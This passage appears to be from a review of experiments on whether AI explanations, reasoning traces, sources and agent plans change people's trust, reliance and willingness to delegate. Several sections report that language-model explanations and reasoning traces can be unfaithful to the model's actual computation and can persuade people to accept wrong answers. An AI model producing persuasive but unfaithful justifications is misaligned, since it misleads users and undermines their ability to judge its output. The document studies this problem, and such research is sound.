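A third of the participants saw only the AI's estimate. Another third also saw a global explanation, a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates across all couples. The rest saw a local explanation, a chart of the factors behind the estimate for that couple. After every revised estimate, half of each group learned what the couple had actually decided.

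Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. The researchers call this weight "behavioral trust", though it measures reliance.

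The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The estimates are the midpoints of the published intervals. A negative effect on error means participants became more accurate.

| What participants received | Reliance, first experiment | Reliance, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
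| Global explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Local explanation | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Feedback increased reliance in both experiments, but only one of the four estimates for explanations was significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability produced no robust gain, but their intervals don't show that it had no effect. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.12 for global explanations, 0.14 for local ones and 0.29 for feedback, all distinguishable from zero. The data therefore fit a small effect of explanations, perhaps half that of feedback. This effect is fragile because it depended on how the researchers treated cases where the participant and the AI nearly agreed from the start.

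Confusing charts are an unlikely reason for the weak effect, since no participant reported difficulty understanding the AI.

The gain from feedback was also less impressive than it looks. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, a person first gives an event a 25% chance, sees that the AI gives it 50%, and then answers 75%. Her weight of advice is 2, so she counts as relying on the AI more than someone who adopted its estimate. With feedback, such overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of estimates, and moves away from the AI's estimate rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Participants who saw only "match" or "no match" may have learned to make bolder guesses. This may account for some of the increase in measured reliance, which would help explain why accuracy improved so little.

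Feedback could also reduce reliance. Participants who learned that following the AI had made an estimate worse gave its next estimate less weight, even though the AI was better than the participants on average. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

### Showing people the model itself

The AI in the speed-dating experiments was too complex to read, so the charts could only summarise it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help.

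All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The main groups differed only in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether its formula was visible. The two-fact formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Because the predictions were identical, any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from the presentation.

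In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model. Participants who could see the shorter formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately, which is good evidence that they understood it.

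They did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's as the estimates of participants who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Greater reliance would have been useful, because participants were less accurate than the model on these apartments.

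Participants who saw the shorter formula trusted the model more but did not rely on it more. Their confidence that the model was right was 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference in confidence did not appear again in a second experiment, in which 750 people priced the same apartments with all prices scaled down to a tenth of the original figures, close to typical American prices.

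The third experiment used the weight of advice, because a participant whose estimate is close to the model's may have already held that view before seeing the prediction. About 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates. Participants again gave the visible two-fact model no more weight than the hidden eight-fact one. They also gave the hidden model's predictions about the same weight when the researchers attributed them to a "human expert".

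The weight of advice can miss one way in which understanding influences people. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants alternated between making an estimate and seeing the model's. Those who saw the shorter formula began to make initial estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had absorbed the formula. The weight of advice measures only the change after the prediction appears, so it does not count this as following the model. The researchers removed the problem by collecting all the initial estimates first, as Ahn and colleagues also did, but this meant that neither experiment could detect people learning to think like the model.

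Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the same amount for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, even though the formula gave them the information needed to explain the error.

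The third experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because participants had already looked at each apartment on its own. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, by warning half of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. A visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but the difference was not significant among those who had. An explanation can therefore help people understand a model while making them less likely to notice that it does not fit a particular case.

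### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

If a model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will make them more accurate, even if they don't understand it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this could account for many earlier successes with explanations. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model's help and explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

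Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge when to follow an AI, using examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI got 65% right. About 100 participants completed each version of each task.

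Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest saw both plus an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, and sometimes also those that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's choice, even when that choice was wrong.

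People working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw its main reasons highlighted. This comparison sets a high bar for explanations, because people can already use a confidence score to help judge when to doubt the AI. It is also the practical comparison, because a confidence score is usually easy to provide.

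The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, participants who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Because an AI with 84% accuracy is right much more often than it is wrong, explanations could cause much more overreliance without affecting average accuracy. In a hypothetical case, if explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right, the overall gain would be about 1.7 points (0.84 × 2). A drop of about 10 points when the AI was wrong would roughly cancel it (0.16 × 10 = 1.6).

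Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw its reasons did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most unaided participants got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough for people to learn to be wary of it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both answers when the AI was unsure. As intended, this made participants less likely to agree with the AI in those cases. But doubting a wrong answer is only useful if a person can then find the right one, and participants were no more accurate overall.

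Participants seemed to like the explanations that researchers had written and adapted to the AI's confidence, even though these did not improve their decisions. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw them said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. The researchers had not planned to analyse these ratings and did not test them for significance. Still, a developer who judged the explanations by user ratings could have called them a success.

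### Feeling informed and receiving an explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 experiment by Silva and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (not the 2020 review of the same name), found a strong link between explanations and trust when it surveyed its 286 participants, even though adding explanations changed little for the same people.

Participants answered 14 questions about imaginary people's choices, each with a suggestion from a virtual agent that was right nine times and wrong five times. One group received only the suggestions, while the other seven also each received a different kind of explanation, such as a flow chart, similar earlier cases, or a sentence about what would have led to a different answer. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the agent and answered 30 questions about how well they understood its explanations and could use them.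 The total score on these 30 questions measures perceived explainability, which the 2019 delegability survey did not include.

Participants who found the agent more explainable tended to trust it more (rank correlation 0.56), but no group trusted it significantly more than any other. Average trust was 63.1 without explanations and ranged from 60.5 to 66.2 with them. Neither the kind of explanation nor its perceived quality detectably affected how often participants took the agent's advice, whether good or bad. The paper's data don't support its closing warning that explanations may increase reliance.

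These results are compatible because people can react very differently to the same explanation. Suppose Dana and Erik see the same flow chart. Dana finds it clear and trusts the agent, while Erik finds it irritating and does not. Across people like them, perceived explainability and trust will be strongly correlated, even though everyone saw the same explanation. A developer therefore cannot use that correlation to predict what would happen if she added a flow chart to a system without one.

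Judging by the published test statistic, the type of explanation accounted for only about 10% of the variation in perceived explainability, after adjustment for ratings participants gave before they were assigned to a group. Participants who saw only suggestions, without any explanation, still averaged 158 on a scale from 30 to 210, compared with about 166 for the other seven groups. Because they were rating statements such as "The explanations were useful" without having seen any, their answers must have partly reflected a general impression of the agent, which could also have influenced their trust. Trust could also have influenced the ratings, if people who already trust an agent are less critical of its reasons.

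Even if feeling informed did cause trust, the effect of supplying explanations would have been small. They raised perceived explainability by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. If trust rose by 0.56 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived explainability, the expected gain in trust would be about

0.27 × 0.56 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

or roughly 1.5 points on the trust scale. An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Silva and colleagues had about 36. Their experiment therefore makes a large effect on trust unlikely but leaves room for a small one. It also had an unusual feature that may have weakened trust in every group, because participants were told that a different agent was answering each question.

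The published research as a whole also suggests a modest link between explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that do not generate text, and found an average correlation of about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). This corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract describes the correlation as "moderate", but the results section describes it as "weak", which is correct on the paper's own scale, where correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak.

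The results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis's estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation in most settings would lie between about 0.01 and 0.37. Explanations may well matter in some settings and hardly at all in others, so the average doesn't reliably predict the correlation for any particular system.

The average is also hard to interpret because Atf and Lewis do not separate perceived explainability from supplied explanations. If every correlation came from an experiment with two equal groups, an average of 0.20 would mean that explanations raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations, about three times the effect on reliance in Ahn and colleagues' experiments. If many came from questionnaires on which people rated both how well a system explained itself and how much they trusted it, the effect of adding an explanation could be far smaller.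 Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation that combines perceived and supplied explanations cannot establish that. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the average also provides little evidence about reliance.

### From taking advice to delegating

In all the experiments discussed so far, a person made the final decision, which often wastes some of what a good AI can offer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

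In Bansal and colleagues' study, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an AI about as good at the task as the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when the AI is clearly superior, people would often get better results by delegating the whole task than by taking advice on it. They would first have to recognise that the AI is superior, and the experiments give little reason to think that explanations help them do so.

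An explanation can affect a person's decision to delegate only if it comes before that decision. Highlighted words in a review, or a chart of the factors behind one couple's score, accompany a particular prediction, so they can influence only decisions about later cases, as with the quiz players' decisions to mute an agent. A global explanation, a visible formula or the AI's record can be shown before any decision to delegate. The advantage of feedback over explanations might therefore be at least as large for delegation, but this is an inference, because Ahn and colleagues did not give participants the option to delegate.

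Taking advice is also a matter of degree, whereas a person either delegates a task or doesn't. Giving the AI slightly more weight changes a participant's estimate by a few points, but a similarly small change in attitude would only change the decision to delegate for the few people who were nearly undecided. Suppose that people's inclination to delegate follows a bell curve and that an explanation increases it by 0.13 standard deviations, roughly the effect on reliance in the speed-dating experiments. If half of people would delegate without the explanation, about 55% would delegate with it. If a tenth would delegate without it, about 12.5% would delegate with it. A company with a million customers might care about either increase, but an experiment with a few hundred people would probably not detect it.

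Explanations could also matter more for the decision to use a system than for how people treat its advice. Participants in these experiments did not decide whether a model would be provided. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they did not study adoption, and that people may be more willing to adopt simple models because they find them more appealing. Policymakers may refuse to let courts use a model unless they can check that it ignores race. Seeing the model's formula could satisfy them, even if it did not lead judges to give the predictions more weight. Without the formula, courts might never use the model.

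The overreliance that Bansal and colleagues found would be more dangerous under delegation. Their participants could read each review and reject the AI's answer, yet the AI's explanations for wrong answers still misled some of them. If persuasive explanations also made people willing to delegate to a poor system, they would not see its mistakes until it had acted.

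## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Researchers had to add explanations to the predictive models they tested, but a language model writes its own in fluent prose and usually includes them whether or not the user asks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this results from training. Developers often tune language models to people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies.

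A language model's explanation of its answer gives reasons to think the answer is right, but need not describe how the model arrived at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Some models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that even these traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation.

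An unfaithful explanation can still help someone decide whether to take a model's advice. Suppose a model answers that fewer than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. A reader can check those figures even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. But she can't learn much from them about how the model will handle the next question, which she needs to know before delegating it.

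### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether people agree more with a model's answers when it explains them. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of people in a pilot got each one right. For each question, participants saw a reply from a fictional model called Theta, half of whose answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves, and they did not learn whether they had answered correctly.

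The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, they asked the model why that answer was correct. They found these explanations similar to what it wrote when asked only the question.

The last column of the table is the average of participants' accuracy on right and wrong replies.

| What the reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
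|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation and no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

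Explanations also seem to have made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 28% of those that came with one.

Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This may not hold for poorer sources, since the researchers found that the links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they opened a link, compared with 24.2% of cases where they had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because more careful participants clicked more.

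The best type of reply depends on how often the model is right. If people agreed with the model at the rates in the table regardless of its accuracy, sources alone would give the best results for a model that is right less than about 57% of the time, and an explanation with sources would be better above that. A system that people choose to use for factual questions is probably above that threshold, so good average results could hide increased overreliance, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

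Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. This suggests that some people read explanations closely enough to notice a plain contradiction. But the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

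### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Participants can be more confident in an answer when the text is longer, even if the extra text does not help them judge the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes, and most participants did not know enough to answer the academic ones without help.

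In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. They were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

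The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Replies with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", and had a median of nine words. Short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. Long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

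Participants were less confident when a model's wording expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants judged the model's answers more accurately, but they still did not answer more of the questions correctly themselves.

### Showing or hiding the reasoning

Several chatbots now show users their reasoning, or a summary of it, as well as an explanation of the answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the effect of this on 752 people who played hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants made an initial decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents if it was correct.

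One group saw only a spinning symbol and the words "AI is thinking". Another saw one line of reasoning leading to the recommendation, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to it. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a personality rating that they knew the AI did not have.

| | Reasoning hidden | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
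|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues, like Ahn and colleagues, use "trust" to mean reliance. Visible reasoning increased agreement with the AI by about four percentage points when participants knew something important that the AI did not, which is when they had most reason to overrule it. The researchers conclude that the reasoning led people to draw less on their own knowledge. The smaller accuracy gains among participants who saw the reasoning are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the reasoning had already slightly improved their accuracy in the first half, leaving them less room to improve in the second.

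The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference here, but in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. Both results could be right if extra text mainly makes people surer of answers they would have accepted anyway.

Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of text, but with only 25 people in each group. Participants had finished high school and judged a model's answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

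| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures do not support this well. Participants who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answers, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so the trace may have helped them tell the two apart. Palod and colleagues also claim in their introduction that traces increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest in the group that saw only the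 answers.

Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 14 points, and probably more because each participant made several judgements. The 15-point difference only just exceeds this margin, so it needs to be tested in a larger experiment, as does the promising result for arguments on both sides.

Participants rated the traces and summaries as the least helpful texts for understanding how the model reached its answer, but the traces may still have influenced their judgements.

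Readers may also miss errors in the reasoning because they accept its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that participants' trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer mistakes. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since someone who misses a mistake has less reason to doubt the verdict.

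### Trust and checking the evidence

These experiments mostly measured agreement or confidence in single answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also asked people how much they trusted the system, so trust can be compared with the use of explanations. Their 208 participants assessed an AI's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed.

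All participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Neither kind of explanation detectably changed trust or reliance. Participants used the AI's verdict for 57.8% of claims when they had an explanation of the verdict, 51.8% when they had an explanation of its certainty, and 54.2% when they had neither. They were far more likely to use right verdicts (73.4%) than wrong ones (35.7%), whichever group they were in. Being able to read the evidence probably helped, since all but three people opened at least some of it.

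After each decision, participants marked on a checklist which information they had used. The two groups given real explanations marked the explanations about 60% of the time. This was far more often than the quiz players mentioned explanations aloud, perhaps because the checklist prompted participants to report them.

People who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more often, but the correlation was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The correlation may have been weaker because the third group had no real explanation to use. People who relied more on the evidence documents tended to trust the AI less, with a correlation of −0.29. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others may have lost trust after checking and finding that the verdict did not fit the evidence.

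Warren and colleagues report a stronger correlation, 0.425, between trust and using the AI's verdicts, but they also report a negative correlation in each of the three groups. These results are compatible only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, and they did not. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

A small experiment suggests that checking evidence can lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 standard deviations. Their reliance on the model did not change significantly, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate change.

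Yet sources can also raise trust. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two responses. Showing where the information came from had the strongest positive effect of the features they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. The results are compatible if a list of sources reassures people who don't open it, while reading the sources exposes mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people opened no links, and adding sources raised participants' confidence even when the model's answer was wrong.

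### Plans shown before an agent acts

An agent can show its user a plan before it acts, and people could use this kind of explanation to decide whether to delegate. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. It wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into an action.

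The researchers randomly assigned 248 participants to four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct result.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted the agent's good and bad plans almost equally. The plans were correct for three of the six tasks and flawed for the other three. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted them, whether the plans were correct or flawed (calculated from the published averages). Across all groups, the correlation between trust and plan quality was 0.056. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice."

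Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The plan for paying the credit card bill had errors, yet the agent working alone completed the task correctly in 78% of cases. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent working alone usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Judging a plan correctly may therefore not be enough to predict the outcome. The researchers also did not assign plan quality at random. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people considered riskier, so other differences between the tasks may have affected trust.

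Letting participants edit the plans or supervise the actions had no significant effect on their overall trust in the agent, and did not improve their ability to tell when to trust it. The effects on performance were mixed. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them when nobody could edit the plan. When participants could edit it, most did not fix the problem, so the agent succeeded in only about one case in eight. For setting alarms, where the original plan was correct, editing reduced the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Supervising the actions helped more with the Japan trip, raising the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Involvement also took more mental effort and lowered participants' confidence.

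Some participants did not want so much detail. One doubted that people need to see the entire plan "as long as the job gets done".

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see an explanation or not and then measured whether they chose to delegate before seeing the output. The experiment by He and colleagues came closest, because participants saw plans before the agent acted. But everyone received a plan, and the researchers decided how much control each participant gave the agent. A direct test would show the plan to only half of the participants, randomly vary its quality, let each person choose between delegating the task and doing it themselves, and pay them based on the result.

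## Why explanations may not change delegation, and when they do

In most of the experiments, explanations had little effect on trust or reliance. If they also have little effect on delegation, it may be because they arrive too late, take too long to check, add nothing to what people already know from the AI's record, or make some people more willing to delegate and others less. People may also want explanations for reasons unrelated to delegation.

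### Explanations that arrive too late

People usually delegate a task before the AI has produced anything to explain, and organisations may decide even earlier. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly separating the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* outlines an arrangement of this kind, in which AI may handle routine cases alone while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. A hospital that adopted it would have to decide in advance which kinds of case count as routine, so the AI's explanation of a particular scan would come too late to affect that decision.

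Explanations of earlier scans could still inform the decision to delegate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, acknowledge that people may better understand a model's abilities over time if explanations accurately reflect its reasoning. But someone would have to read many explanations to gain that understanding.

Timing can't be the only obstacle, because explanations also had small effects in experiments on advice, where they arrived in time. An early explanation doesn't necessarily help either, as He and colleagues found with agents' plans.

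### The cost of checking

People often delegate to save time, and reading an explanation uses some of that time up. If the only benefit of an explanation is to catch errors, it is worth reading when

share of errors it catches × error rate × cost of an error > reading time

Suppose Nadia has an assistant that files her expense claims. She loses 60 minutes to each mistake, and reading the assistant's explanations would let her prevent 30% of its mistakes. If it gets 5% of claims wrong, reading saves her an average of 0.9 minutes per claim (0.30 × 0.05 × 60). If it gets 30% wrong, reading saves her 5.4 minutes. An explanation that takes two minutes to read is therefore worth her time only with the less accurate assistant. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which shows the average time each claim would take her.

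| Error rate | Delegate without reading | Delegate and read for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 30% | 18.0 minutes | 14.6 minutes |

Nadia should delegate a claim if that takes her less time than filing it herself. With the worse assistant, the explanation changes her decision only for claims that would take her between 14.6 and 18 minutes to file. She would file shorter claims herself and delegate longer ones with or without the explanation. With the better assistant, the explanation changes none of her decisions. So an explanation can be well worth reading even if it changes very few decisions about whether to delegate.

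Explanations are more worth reading when mistakes waste more time. If each mistake took up ten hours of Nadia's time, reading the explanations would save her nine minutes per claim, even with the better assistant. This fits the 2019 survey, in which respondents tended to want reasons on risky tasks.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. In five experiments, 731 people recruited on Prolific solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. In the main task, they chose which of four exits led out of the maze. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could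 catch the mistake.

Highlighting the suggested path made no detectable difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Checking a path through a small maze takes about as long as solving the maze, but on a large one checking is much less work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and participants who had them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those with no explanation. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

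In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. An explanation that lets people see every error at a glance would be worth having even with a very reliable AI. With the better assistant, Nadia would save almost three minutes per claim and could safely delegate even very short ones.

The last experiment comes closest to delegation because participants chose how they wanted to work before they saw a suggestion. They could accept lower pay in return for an explanation, and they gave up more pay for one on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

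Mazes suit this argument unusually well because a path is either open or blocked. Fok and Weld extend the argument to other tasks, proposing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader can't, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Many decisions are even harder to verify, such as whether to approve a loan, because nobody can check in advance whether the borrower will repay it.

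Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier research. In five of them, including the mazes, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and the explanations seem to have contributed. Fok and Weld classify all five explanations as allowing verification. In three more, the combination also outperformed both, but it did so without explanations too. In the other 21, it did not outperform both. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments had been published. The pattern would be more convincing if other people, who did not know the results, had rated how easy the answers were to verify.

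The time and effort of checking would be a poor explanation for people's behaviour if they routinely ignored checks that were quick, reliable and valuable. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, but they were not necessarily ignoring a quick check, because opening a link also meant reading the page behind it.

### When a track record is enough

A person deciding whether to delegate mainly needs to know how often the AI gets this kind of task right, and its past results are more direct evidence of that than its explanations are. In the speed-dating experiments, feedback raised reliance more than explanations did, and quiz teams muted agents largely based on their recent accuracy.

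Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by whether it turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This standard suits delegation especially well because people have to decide whether to delegate before anyone knows the outcome.

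A track record is more useful when the person knows which cases it covers. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers recognise such scenes and set the exposure themselves. They only need to know when the automatic exposure tends to go wrong, and can do without an explanation of each setting. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely improve on this kind of knowledge unless they let people verify the answer.

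A track record may not show how a tool will perform in new conditions. A photographer who has worked only in summer, for example, has no record of how the camera handles snow. An explanation can sometimes reveal a problem that the track record has not, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. If a track record substitutes for explanations, explanations should affect delegation most when the AI is new or the task is unlike its earlier ones. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether participants see a record, an explanation, both or neither.

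### Effects that cancel out

A good explanation should make people trust an AI's sound decisions more and its unsound ones less. Suppose half of an AI's explanations reveal a sensible method and make people 10 percentage points more likely to delegate, while the other half reveal a poor method and make them 10 points less likely. The average rate of delegation would not change, even though the explanations had improved many people's decisions about whether to delegate.

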